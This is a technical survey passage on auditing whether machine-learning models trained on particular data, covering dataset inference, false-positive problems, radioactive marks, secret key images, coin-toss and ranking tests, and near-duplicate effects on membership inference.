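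Maini and colleagues ran an ImageNet experiment with a Wide ResNet-50-2 as the owner's network and tested two other public networks, AlexNet and InceptionV3. The test flagged both as trained on the owner's data, with p-values of about 10⁻³ or lower. Both had been trained on ImageNet, so the experiment shows that the test can detect use at this scale. It does not show whether the test would wrongly flag a network that had not used ImageNet, because it included no network trained on other photographs of the same classes.

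### Accusations against innocent networks

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran that check on CIFAR in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*. They pointed out that the original "independent" network had trained on the same public images that were used as examples of non-members to train the scoring network. This probably gave those images larger margins and made the independent network seem less likely to have used the disputed images than a real competitor's network would.

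Szyller and colleagues instead split the CIFAR training images into two random halves. The owner trained on one half and an honest competitor on the other. The public images were again the CIFAR test set. Each test used 10 private images, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| Suspect network trained on | Correct verdict | p-value, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the owner's half | stolen | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ |
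| the other half | inconclusive | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² |
| the public images | inconclusive | 0.46 | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the test wrongly flagged the honest competitor with high confidence. Revealing more private images, up to 100, increased that confidence. Adding some of the competitor's images to the scoring network's training data did not help, nor did enlarging the network.

The cause of the false positives is less clear. Szyller and colleagues prove that two networks trained on data from the same source will, with a probability of at least one half, have similar average margins. This implies only that the test has trouble telling a network trained on the private images from one that was not, and it could just as well find that neither was. If the private and public images really came from the same source, a network that trained on neither group should treat them alike. A strong false positive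 therefore suggests that the two groups differ in some way other than membership, which the experiments do not identify.

The method can also miss real use. When the suspect trained on the owner's images but replaced each one with a version altered to fool the network (adversarial training), the p-values were 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

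A dishonest owner can also make independent networks look stolen by preparing altered images, as *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed. This attack defeated dataset inference, among other schemes.

Later work still pools weak signals but makes a stricter comparison, usually between the suspect collection and held-out data from the same source. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), to which Maini also contributed, tested this approach on language models trained on a large public text collection called the Pile. It identified the training data in every subset of the Pile, while tests on single documents were unreliable. This shows that pooling can work on large models, but the risk remains for an owner who has no held-out data from the same source. Szyller and colleagues suggest calibrating the test with many shadow models, which would show directly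 how networks that weren't trained on the collection respond.

### Estimating the share used

A yes-or-no test works poorly when a developer used only part of a collection. Tong and colleagues varied the share of the images used in training and found that the answers from dataset inference fluctuated. The test could report that the collection was used when the developer had trained on 50% of it, but that it was not used when the developer had trained on 60%. They instead estimate what share of the collection was used.

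The simplest estimate is to run a membership test on every image and count the positives, but this is badly biased. If the test flags 30% of non-members, it will suggest that a developer who used nothing used 30%. The correction follows from the two error rates. If the developer used a share p of the collection, the expected share of flagged images is q = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR, so

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

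In the example with rates of 54% and 50%, if the test flags 52% of a collection's images, the estimate is that half of them were used. But dividing by the difference between the rates magnifies chance errors. With 500 images, q has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, which becomes 56 points after dividing by 0.04, so the estimate is useless. For a test with rates of 70% and 30%, the error is only about 5 points.

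Tong and colleagues measured the two rates on shadow models trained on random halves of the collection, using Zarifzadeh and colleagues' RMIA as the membership test. They tried 21 true shares from 0 to 100%, ran 30 trials of each, and reported the average error at the share where this average was highest. The table gives these errors in percentage points, for networks including a wide ResNet called WRN28-2. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

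| Network and dataset | Counting positives, 1 shadow model | Corrected, 1 shadow model | Corrected, 42 shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN28-2, CIFAR-10 | 48.2 | 18.4 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| WRN28-2, CIFAR-100 | 16.8 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| WRN28-2, Tiny-ImageNet | 14.8 | 5.8 | 1.8 |

The largest errors are for the WRN28-2 on CIFAR-10, which generalises well and so leaves the smallest difference between the two rates. With a single shadow model, the error for this network is at least 10 points, although Tong and colleagues describe the maximum as below 10. Larger collections gave better estimates. With 42 shadow models, the error for this network fell from 7.2 points for a collection of 500 images to 4.4 points for 25,000.

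The correction assumes that the developer chose images at random. In a test where the developer preferred the most informative images, the error rose from 6.2 to 10.9 points. These images are often the easiest for a membership test to detect, so average error rates no longer apply to the images in use.

Training even one shadow model takes too much computation for the largest networks. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step for image generators trained on ImageNet-1k. The method uses a second generator of a different type to make altered versions of the suspect images, and treats these as non-members. It also passes the suspect images through the same encoder and decoder, so that both groups have the same artefacts. It then estimates the share of suspect images to which the tested generator responds differently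 than to the altered ones.

With 1,000 suspect images and a generator of 1.5 billion weights, the average error was 5.8 points. The procedure took about 43 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with more than 1,500 hours to train a single shadow model. The tests didn't include any collection that the generator had not used at all, so they don't show how often the method would wrongly indicate that a developer had used a collection. They also don't show whether the method works on classifiers.

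### Recognising a collection's style

A dataset-level test detects that a network treats two groups of images differently, but a small difference in the images themselves can have the same effect as training. Suppose the suspect images are slightly easier than the comparison images, so the test flags 51% of them rather than 50% even though the network never trained on them. With 2,500 images, the z-score is 1, which is too low to attract attention. With 40,000 images, it is 4. Collecting more images makes a biased comparison more convincing but no more correct, much as in Szyller and colleagues' experiment.

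Image collections have recognisable styles. Sablayrolles and colleagues cite a 2011 finding by Torralba and Efros that a simple classifier can identify with high accuracy which dataset an image comes from. A network can learn a collection's style from other images by the same people, so even a strong response to that style does not prove that the network trained on the images in question.

Some recent tests use style on purpose. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) look inside text classifiers for accidental links between words and labels, which differ between datasets because of how people collected and labelled them. They train a reference model on the suspect dataset alone and measure how closely its links match those in the model under test. On average, this identified the training datasets better than RMIA and LiRA, with the largest gain where the datasets had distinctive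 content. The test helps identify which of several known datasets went into a model. But a model trained on different texts from the same source would probably show the same links, so a match is evidence about the source more than about particular texts.

Other recent tests look for effects that depend more directly on training. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) study models that predict missing entries in tables after reading some labelled rows. In one probe, the tester adds copies of the questions, with wrong answers, to the labelled rows. A model that has never trained on the table can only follow the wrong answers, while one that has may still give the right ones. Single signals like this were weak, but combinations of signals from a set of 678 features reached an AUC of up to 0.99, depending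 on the model. An outside tester who knows only tables that were not used in training flags any table that produces unusual responses from the model, but a table could be unusual for other reasons.

For image networks trained without labels, *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (2025) relies on such networks being better at filling in hidden parts of images they trained on. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) compared its own test with one that uses images marked in advance, and the marked-image test also flagged networks that had not trained on the images. For image generators, *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) found that detection improved steadily as the set of images grew.

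Randomly splitting one collection into members and non-members is the most reliable way to separate the effect of training from differences in style. Łapacz and colleagues test only models with such a split, because without one a difference between the groups cannot be reliably attributed to training. Benchmarks have often lacked this kind of split. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, rates the difference in content between members and non-members in an earlier benchmark as high. It provides 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of three stages of training, and confirms membership by matching files against the public training data.

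An owner can create a random split by withholding randomly chosen images and publishing the rest. If the network then treats the published images differently from the withheld ones, the difference cannot come from the subject matter or the camera, except by chance. An owner whose whole collection is already online cannot do this and has to find comparison images elsewhere. Any difference in style between those images and the collection can then be mistaken for evidence of use.

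## Marking images in advance so that their use can be detected

Marking gives an image owner something more definite to test for than accidental traces. Before publishing her images, she slightly alters some of them, following a secret pattern chosen at random. A network that never trained on them can match the pattern only by chance, and because she knows how she chose it, she can calculate the probability of such a match.

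### Radioactive data

*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) puts the mark in an image's features, because training ignores patterns that don't help with classification, and so an ordinary watermark in the pixels does not work. The features φ(x) are the d numbers that the network computes for an image x and passes to its last layer. The last layer has d weights, w, for each class, and the network chooses the class whose w has the largest inner product with φ(x).

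1. The owner takes a trained network, the marker network, and draws one random direction u in its feature space for each class.
2. She adjusts the pixels of each chosen image so that its features move along the u of its class. She leaves the label unchanged and publishes the image.
3. Someone trains a new network on a dataset that includes the marked images.
4. The owner checks whether the weights w of each class in the new network point along u.

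In the second step, the owner looks for the altered image x̃ that minimises

−(φ(x̃) − φ(x)) · u + λ₁ ‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂ ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖

The first term rewards movement along u, and the other two keep the pixels and the features close to the original. The owner also caps the change in each pixel, and averages over random crops so that the mark survives data augmentation. The published marks changed pixels by about 2 brightness levels out of 255 on average, a change people cannot see.

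The mark reaches the weights because each training step adds a weighted sum of image features to w. All marked images of a class share the shift along u, so it accumulates over many steps. The owner measures the result with the cosine

c(u, w) = u · w / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the network did not train on marked images, u is a random direction unrelated to w, and the chance of a cosine of at least τ is

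P(c ≥ τ) = ∫ (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) dt / B(½, (d−1)/2), integrated from τ to 1

where B is the beta function. (The formula printed in the paper gives the chance of a cosine between −τ and τ.) The cosine then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/d. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the standard deviation is 0.044, and a cosine of 0.1 arises by luck about 1.2% of the time.

A new network arranges its features differently from the marker network. The owner therefore runs unmarked images through both networks, fits a linear map between their features, and uses that map to translate the new network's weights before computing the cosines.

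One class rarely settles the question, so the owner combines the p-values p₁, …, p_k of all k classes by Fisher's method:

Z = −2 · Σ ln pᵢ

Without marked images, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Z then has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 63. If every class gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.3, Z would be about 2,408, and a value that high would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries.

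### Results on ImageNet

Sablayrolles and colleagues first retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18 on features from the original network. With 1% of the training images marked, the detection test gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁸, and accuracy fell by about a quarter of a percentage point. Detection is harder when the whole network is trained from scratch, because the new features need not resemble the old ones. For a ResNet-18 trained this way, again with 1% of the images marked, the p-value was still about 10⁻⁴, and accuracy did not noticeably change.

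The table gives the p-values for other networks trained from scratch on images that the owner had marked with a ResNet-18. The last row is for a network trained to imitate the outputs of a marked ResNet-18 (distillation).

| Network | 1% marked | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻¹³¹ | below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| DenseNet-121 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴¹ | 10⁻¹³⁸ | below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |
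| VGG-16 | 0.007 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻³³ | 10⁻¹⁰⁷ |
| Copy of a ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻³⁴ | 10⁻¹³⁷ |

Augmentation strengthened the mark, although it weakens accidental traces. With central crops only, the p-value for ResNet-18 was 0.22 when 1% of the training images were marked and 0.02 when 2% were. With random crops, it was about 10⁻¹³ at 2%. Sablayrolles and colleagues suggest that the network learns the marking direction u better because the crops vary while their features all shift along u.

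A match also has to be rare in networks that did not train on marked images. Two such networks, both public and trained on ImageNet, gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, so the test correctly found no match. A backdoor, which is a trigger pattern blended into the images of one class so that the network learns to associate the pattern with the class, was less reliable. The trained network responded to the trigger but also to any random noise, so its response was not evidence that it had trained on those images.

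The cosine test needs the network's weights. An owner who can only query the network can compare its loss on marked and unmarked versions of the same images, but this worked only when at least 20% of the training images were marked. If the network returns full probabilities, the owner can instead train a copy on its outputs and test the copy's weights, as in the last row of the table. This takes many queries.

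### Small datasets and trainers who resist

On ImageNet, Fisher's method can combine evidence from 1,000 classes. Tekgul and Asokan (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR images with 10% or 20% of them marked. With 500 images per class, the weight test failed at the 5% level for sets of 10 and 30 classes but succeeded for 50 and 100 classes. It also succeeded for 10 classes with 5,000 images each. The loss comparison indicated use in every case, but it provides no p-value to measure the strength of the evidence.

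Tekgul and Asokan improved the weight test by using the marked images to fit the map between the two networks. For CIFAR-100 with 10% of images marked, the p-value fell from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷², and the test still failed only on the set with 10 classes and 500 images per class. However, this change weakens the guarantee because the map now depends on u, so the cosine no longer has to follow the formula even in a network trained without marked images. Three such networks gave ordinary p-values between 0.14 and 0.54, which is reassuring but isn't a proof.

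The marks also remained detectable after an attempt to remove them by training a second network on the first one's outputs. The improved test detected them in every case where it had worked on the first network. The loss comparison failed for two of the second networks, both of which had lost much of their accuracy.

Neither study establishes what happens when a trainer knows about the scheme and adapts to it. Sablayrolles and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer who analysed the features would probably find the marking direction. They call their method a proof of concept that withstands changes of network or training procedure, provided that nobody is trying to remove the mark. Tekgul and Asokan leave open whether a trainer could interfere with a test that relies on querying the model.

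### Secret key images

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi, 2025) describes a mark that the owner can check from the few most likely labels a network returns for an image.

1. The owner generates key images of pure random noise and draws a random label for each.
2. She trains a network of her own on the unmarked dataset. For each key, she picks training images that already carry the key's label and alters them slightly until their loss gradient (its slope with respect to the weights) points the same way as the key's.
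3. She publishes the dataset with the altered images and keeps the keys to herself.
4. She shows the keys to a suspect network and counts how often the key's label is among the network's ten most likely labels.

A training step on the altered images changes the weights in roughly the same way as a step on the key would, so the network can learn the key's label without ever training on the key. Because the key is noise, it has no correct label, and learning one should do little harm to the network's accuracy on real photographs.

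If the network did not train on the altered images, each random label is among its top ten with probability 10/1,000, or 1%. With K keys and q = 0.01, the chance of at least h hits is

p = Σ C(K, z) · q^z · (1 − q)^(K−z), summed over z from h to K

where C(K, z) is the number of ways to choose z keys out of K. With ten keys, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the chance of at least two is 0.4%. Eight hits would happen by luck about 4 times in 10¹⁵. The calculation holds however oddly the network responds to noise, because the randomness is in the labels.

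Bouaziz and colleagues generated 20 keys and kept the ten for which the alterations had worked best, so the remaining labels are not strictly random. This can't matter much, because even if the selection always kept the keys that hit by chance, the chance of two hits would be at most 1.7%, the chance of two among all 20.

On ImageNet, they altered 0.1% of the training images, about 1,300, and trained small vision transformers on the altered dataset. The networks recognised 8.75 of the ten keys on average, and their accuracy on unseen images was 64.2%, the same as without the alterations. The test identified all four networks trained on the altered dataset and raised no false alarms. Two backdoor methods with the same share of altered images identified none. The method of *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (2022), which looks for small shifts in a network's outputs, identified 53%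 of the networks trained on marked images and wrongly flagged 20% of those not trained on marked images.

The number of keys recognised depends heavily on the share of altered images. At 0.01%, about 130 photographs, the networks recognised half a key on average, and at 0.001% they recognised none. The effect persisted with longer training. After 800 passes, the network was 79.4% accurate on unseen images and still recognised 8.5 keys.

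The method is less robust when the owner wrongly guesses the developer's training set-up. The table below shows the number of keys recognised out of ten, averaged over four networks. "Light" augmentation means flips, resizing and crops, and "heavy" adds blur, colour changes and mixtures of two images. The rows with two different networks come from the 2024 version of the paper.

| Owner's network | Owner's augmentation | Developer's network | Developer's augmentation | Keys recognised |
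|---|---|---|---|---|
| small transformer | light | small transformer | light | 10 |
| small transformer | heavy | small transformer | heavy | 8.75 |
| small transformer | light | small transformer | heavy | 3.25 |
| small transformer | heavy | small transformer | light | 1.5 |
| small transformer | light | medium transformer | heavy | 6 |
| ResNet-18 | light | ResNet-34 | heavy | 5.25 |
| ResNet-18 | light | ResNet-50 | heavy | 1.5 |
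| ResNet-18 | light | small transformer | heavy | 1 |
| tiny transformer | light | ResNet-50 | heavy | 1.25 |

A network not trained on the marked images would recognise 0.1 keys on average. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that the marks are robust even in the hardest cases, but this is too generous for pairs like those in the last three rows. A real tester has only one suspect network, and such a network could recognise one key by luck nearly 10% of the time. Bouaziz and colleagues get stronger figures by combining the p-values of four networks, but all four were tested on the same keys, so a single lucky label could count four times.

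The alterations are also easier to see than the radioactive ones, at about 10 brightness levels out of 255 on average, and a few images show faint patterns. Three standard detectors of tampered training data did little better than guessing at finding them. Bouaziz and colleagues think that a developer might still find them by inspecting groups of images by hand.

### Publishing one of two versions

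Both methods so far require the owner to control a whole labelled dataset, or at least to know what labels the developer will use. A photographer whose pictures are mixed with other people's usually can't meet either condition. *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) presents a method without this requirement. The owner makes two versions of each image, x + δ and x − δ, where δ is a faint pattern chosen to make the two as different as possible to a network. She tosses a coin to decide which version to publish and keeps the other secret.

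Later she runs a membership test on both versions of each image and counts how often the published one looks more like a member. If the network did not train on her images, this has a 50% chance of happening in each comparison. For 5,000 images, the expected count is then 2,500 with a standard deviation of 35, and a count of 2,600 or more would occur by chance about once in 430 tries. The comparisons are independent even when the images are not, so near-duplicates cannot produce false alarms as they can in an unmarked dataset-level test. To save queries, she can examine the pairs in random order and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Huang and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit, which is 5% in their experiments.

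They compared this with radioactive data on 20 networks per setting. Their test used only the labels the networks returned, while the radioactive data test used the weights and the correct classes. The table gives the number of networks in which each test detected the marked images.

| Dataset | Test | 1% marked | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Huang and colleagues | 8 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
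| CIFAR-10 | radioactive data | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Huang and colleagues | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | radioactive data | 5 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Huang and colleagues | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | radioactive data | 8 | 18 | 20 | 20 |

The weak result on CIFAR-10 fits the pattern for accidental traces, which are also fainter in networks that learn a few classes from many images each. The coin-toss test removes the doubt about how a network that wasn't trained on the images would behave, but it still relies on memorisation, so it cannot detect the use of images that left no trace in the network.

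Marks from different owners did not interfere with each other. When ten owners each marked a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, the test succeeded in all 200 attempts, while the radioactive data test succeeded in 90. The first test also worked on image networks trained without labels, although the owner then had to query the network with far more of her images.

Huang and colleagues tried several countermeasures on CIFAR-100, where a network trained without them was 74.3% accurate. None hid the use of the images while keeping that accuracy. When the tester could see only the network's predicted labels, differentially private training reduced detection to 2 of 20 networks, but accuracy fell to 64.1%. Stopping training early reduced detection to 3 of 20, with 67.1% accuracy. The loss of accuracy may be smaller in practice for a developer who starts from a network trained on other images,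 since Tobaben and colleagues found that differential privacy then often reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Schemes from 2025 and 2026

To help owners with fewer images, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2025) extended their method to individual images in *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models*, again with an adjustable limit on false alarms. They tested it on classifiers, on networks trained without labels and on CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. They also used it to check two methods meant to make a network forget chosen images. Neither method removed the influence of those images from the classifiers or from CLIP, even when performance fell by about 10%.

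Other schemes make the images easier to memorise. *Anonymity Unveiled* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) presents a tool for ordinary people who want to know whether someone trained a model on their photographs. The tool blends an unusual feature into each picture while keeping most of the original, so that the network has to memorise the result. It then applies a membership test based on the loss, since unusual images are the most exposed to such tests. *HoneyImage* (2025) starts from images that are already hard to classify and alters only a small number of them. In experiments on four datasets, this method detected use reliably with little effect on accuracy.

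Backdoors are still used, for example in *X-Mark* (2026), a scheme for medical images. A trained generator adds a separate faint mark to the important region of each chosen scan from one class. The owner later adds marks to scans from other classes and tests whether the suspect network misclassifies them. The labels stay correct, but a medical classifier trained on the data learns to make a mistake whenever the mark appears. Backdoor tests also rely on an assumption about how networks that were not trained on the marked data treat marked images, and Bouaziz and colleagues criticise this assumption as lacking theoretical support.

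### What the owner must do before release

Images have to be marked before they are public. An owner cannot mark copies that already circulate on the web, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) points out, and is left with tests that don't require marks. *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* gives the example of a face recognition system trained on public surveillance footage, which the people filmed cannot edit. For such cases it proposes physical marks, meaning distinctive objects present in the scene during recording, and tests them on face recognition.

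Detection also requires the developer to have trained on enough marked images. The radioactive data method worked when 1% of ImageNet, about 12,800 photographs, was marked. A photographer with 1,000 pictures in a collection of 100 million accounts for only 0.001% of it. Real training sets also contain duplicates, synthetic images and later additions, which the ImageNet experiments did not include.

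Finally, the owner has to keep the key secret and be able to show when she chose it. Anyone who learns the key can look for the mark, so showing it to a court or a rival's expert may make it useless for later cases. An owner who chose the key after seeing the suspect network could cheat by trying random sets of labels until one matched. With ten noise images and a threshold of two hits, about one set in 230 would match an innocent network, and a computer can try thousands in seconds. The owner can rule this out by lodging the key with a trusted third party, or publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, before she releases the images.

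## What a test result proves about where training data came from

An owner who marked her images before publishing them can calculate how often her test would give a positive result for a model that was not trained on them. Most owners have no marks and must estimate that rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody outside the company can estimate it for a large commercial model. They are considering lawsuits in which an owner tries to convince a judge that a company trained a text or image generator on her work. The argument also applies to image classifiers, although it is weaker where the training recipe is public and retraining takes little compute.

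### The false-positive rate of an accusation

Zhang and colleagues start by defining an innocent developer. Suppose a developer collects a dataset that includes image x, then tosses a coin to decide whether to delete x before training. The developer is innocent if the coin led to the deletion. For a test on x, the false-positive rate is then

FPR = P(the test flags x), over networks trained on the dataset without x

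In this definition, the image x stays fixed and the training varies. In the laboratory, a researcher can train 1,000 small networks without x and count how many the test flags. An outsider who suspects that a deployed model was trained on x can't do this, because she doesn't know what else is in the training set, usually doesn't know the exact training procedure, and could rarely afford to repeat it.

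Testers often estimate the false alarm rate by running the test on images that the developer cannot have used, such as photographs taken after training ended. This measures the rate across images for one network, which can differ greatly from the rate across networks trained without a particular image x. Zhang and colleagues construct an extreme case in which half of all networks trained without x happen to have a loss of 0 on it and the other half a loss of 1, while every other unseen image always has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 raises no false alarms on the other unseen images, so the estimated rate is zero, but the test would wrongly flag half of the developers who did not train on x.

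Comparison items collected later also tend to differ from the disputed ones. Newer articles mention newer events, and newer photographs come from newer cameras. For language models, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that, on several published benchmarks, simple classifiers that never query the model separate members from non-members better than the best reported tests do.

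A tester can reduce the difference between the two groups of items by choosing them from just before and just after the date the developer stopped collecting data. But this works only for items from around that date. The developer may have copied a particular website a year earlier, in which case none of the tested items from that site were in the training set, even if older ones were. Some developers also add later data without changing the official date.

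Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests in research on privacy defences and in audits where the auditor controls the training, because in both cases the tester can train networks without the image.

### Ranking the published version among its alternatives

The false-positive rate is much easier to calculate if the owner supplies the randomness herself. In the ranking test, she prepares N candidates before publication, draws one at random, publishes it and keeps the others secret. Later she computes the suspect network's loss on all N candidates and sorts them. If she makes an accusation only when the published candidate is among the k lowest losses, then

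FPR ≤ k / N

The proof applies to any network whose training did not depend on her draw. The network's losses put the candidates in a fixed order, and at most k of them can be in the first k places, so her random draw picks one of those with probability at most k/N. This bound does not depend on the network's design, the rest of its training set or the training procedure.

A photographer could, for example, prepare 1,000 versions of a picture, each with a different faint noise pattern, and publish one chosen at random. If she declares a match only when the published version has the lowest loss of the 1,000, the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000. The network may behave strangely on one version, as in the extreme case above, but she is unlikely to have published that one. The rate applies to each test, so an owner who checks 1,000 models that were not trained on the picture should expect up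 to one false match.

The bound doesn't guarantee that the test will detect real use. A classifier trained on one version may respond almost identically to the other 999, since they show the same picture. The coin-toss scheme of Huang and colleagues is the same kind of ranking, but with two candidates and repeated over many images. For this reason, they chose the two versions to be as different as possible to a network.

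The draw must also have no influence on the rest of the training set. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still have a lower loss on the published book than on a copy with the other name, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. The ranking test would then wrongly suggest that the developer had used the book. Unpublished drafts have the same problem when used as the alternatives, and they are also usually less polished than the published one.

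Two of the three kinds of evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept are random canaries and watermarks. A random canary is a meaningless string that the owner hides in a web page's code. Nobody reads or quotes it, so the choice of string cannot affect other pages. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that follows a secret random key. In text, the key can divide the vocabulary into two lists, and the writer's software slightly favours one of them. In one example, a passage contained 28 words from the favoured list, when about 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of this by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Image watermarks work on the same principle.

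The third kind of evidence is extraction, in which the model reproduces the disputed work itself. If a tester tries P prompts and each has U equally likely continuations, the chance that a model not trained on the work produces the disputed text is at most roughly P/U. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence of training on a particular work, because hardly any other continuation is plausible, but reproducing several sentences of a particular news report is nearly conclusive. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, so the bound serves only to explain why long, unusual passages are convincing.

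An ordinary classifier does not produce pictures, so extraction has no direct counterpart for it. An owner of unmarked images who suspects a classifier therefore usually has none of the three. The closest substitute is to withhold a random part of a collection before publishing the rest. This also gives her a random draw that she controls.

### Neighbours of training images

A tester who can retrain the network without a disputed image still has to decide whether to remove crops, re-encoded copies and other photographs from the same series. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial in which the developer bases its defence on similar images. An auditor gives the judge a list of images flagged by a membership test. The developer then searches a public collection for images that its network represents in nearly the same way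 and that everyone agrees were not in the training set. If the test flags those as well, the auditor's stated false-positive rate doesn't apply to the disputed images.

Rezaei and Liu tested this on CIFAR-10 networks, using neighbours with the same label from the larger CINIC-10 collection. For a ResNet-20, LiRA's lowest achievable false-positive rate was 0.011% on ordinary non-members, but the rate on the neighbours was about 1.1%, or 103 times as high. For an older and smaller network, the rates were 0.034% and about 1.1%, a 32-fold difference.

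LiRA therefore flagged about 1% of the close neighbours of highly exposed images. At a similar threshold, it detected only 0.57% of the ResNet-20's members, so it was about twice as likely to flag one of these neighbours as an average member. The networks overfitted heavily, so these figures may not carry over to better-trained ones. The ResNet-20, for example, labelled 98% of its training images correctly but only 75% of unseen images.

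Forensic scientists have faced similar problems. Rezaei and Liu point out that DNA analysts calculate the chance of a random match within the relevant population group, because genetic variants differ in frequency between groups. In early studies of firearm examination, the right gun was always among the options, and examiners' false-positive rate was 0.02%. In a later study without that guarantee, the rate was 1.5%.

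### Separating an image from its family

A neighbour test shows that false alarms occur, but it doesn't measure how much of the evidence comes from the image itself. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by separately varying whether the exact record was in the training set and whether other members of its near-duplicate family were. An ordinary membership test compares only the case where the record is present without other family members and the case where the whole family is absent. A tester who cannot see the training set may be dealing with a case where other family members are present, with or without the record.

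In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Liu and colleagues created the image families by shifting and otherwise transforming the target images while keeping their labels. They measured detection as 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. For the most vulnerable images, detection fell from 0.55 to 0.11 when eight close variants were also in the training set. Adding other images of the same class changed it by only −0.03, so the variants lower detection because they repeat the image's content.

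With no variants in the training set, the test flagged 37% of members and 7% of non-members at a threshold meant to flag 5% of non-members. With the eight variants present, the same threshold flagged 61% of members and 59% of non-members. Liu and colleagues then recalibrated the test with shadow models that had also trained on the variants, and it flagged 11% of each group. A positive result from the recalibrated test is therefore no evidence that the exact image was in the training set, even for a tester who knows the whole family of variants.

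The results for news articles were more extreme. Liu and colleagues took 200 articles from CC-News that had reworked or syndicated versions elsewhere in the collection, and repeatedly adapted a 2.8-billion-weight language model to the collection, with and without each article. They calibrated LiRA to a 1% false-positive rate in the usual way, on models trained without the article or its relatives. When the article was absent but a relative was in the training data, the test called the article a member 99.7% of the time. A positive result multiplied the odds of membership by about 62 when no relatives were in the training data, but left the odds unchanged when relatives were present.

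The error rate in practice depends on how many of the absent records have relatives in the training set. If that share is s,

actual FPR = (1 − s) · FPR without relatives + s · FPR with relatives

If the two rates are 1% and 99.7%, a share of 10% gives an actual false positive rate of about 11%, eleven times the nominal 1%. Removing near-duplicates before training does not eliminate these errors. Liu and colleagues removed all pairs with a similarity above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and retrained. At a nominal rate of 5%, the test still wrongly flagged 92% to 99% of the absent articles whose remaining relatives had a similarity of at least 0.5. Paraphrases that shared hardly any wording caused an error rate of only about 10%.

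### Why classifiers and language models differ

Close variants nearly erased the evidence for the exact image in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but left some evidence for the exact article in the news experiment. When the tester knew that variants were present, the AUC for detecting the exact item was 0.52 for images and 0.75 for articles.

This difference between classifiers and language models comes from their training objectives. A classifier has to produce one label per image, and it can learn that label from eight variants of a photograph almost as well as from the photograph itself. Once it has learned the label, the loss is close to zero and training on the original adds little. A language model has to predict every next word, so it can learn many details from an article that related articles lack, and each exposure to the exact text can lower the loss further.

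Liu and colleagues describe the classifier with a simple model in which the network's score for an image grows as n/(n + c), where n is the number of copies or close variants in training and c is a constant. If k variants are already there, the image's own contribution, relative to its contribution when it is alone, is

c(1 + c) / ((k + c)(k + 1 + c))

The fitted value of c is about 3.5. At that value, one variant reduces the contribution to 64% of its original size, and eight reduce it to 11%. The fit is rough, explaining about 74% of the variation, but it shows why the first few variants cause most of the reduction.

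A matched experiment supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the same news items, once to sort them by topic and once to predict the next word. Here, each item's family consisted of its paraphrases. With the family present, the AUC for detecting the exact item was 0.53 for the model trained to sort and 1.00 for the model trained to predict the next word.

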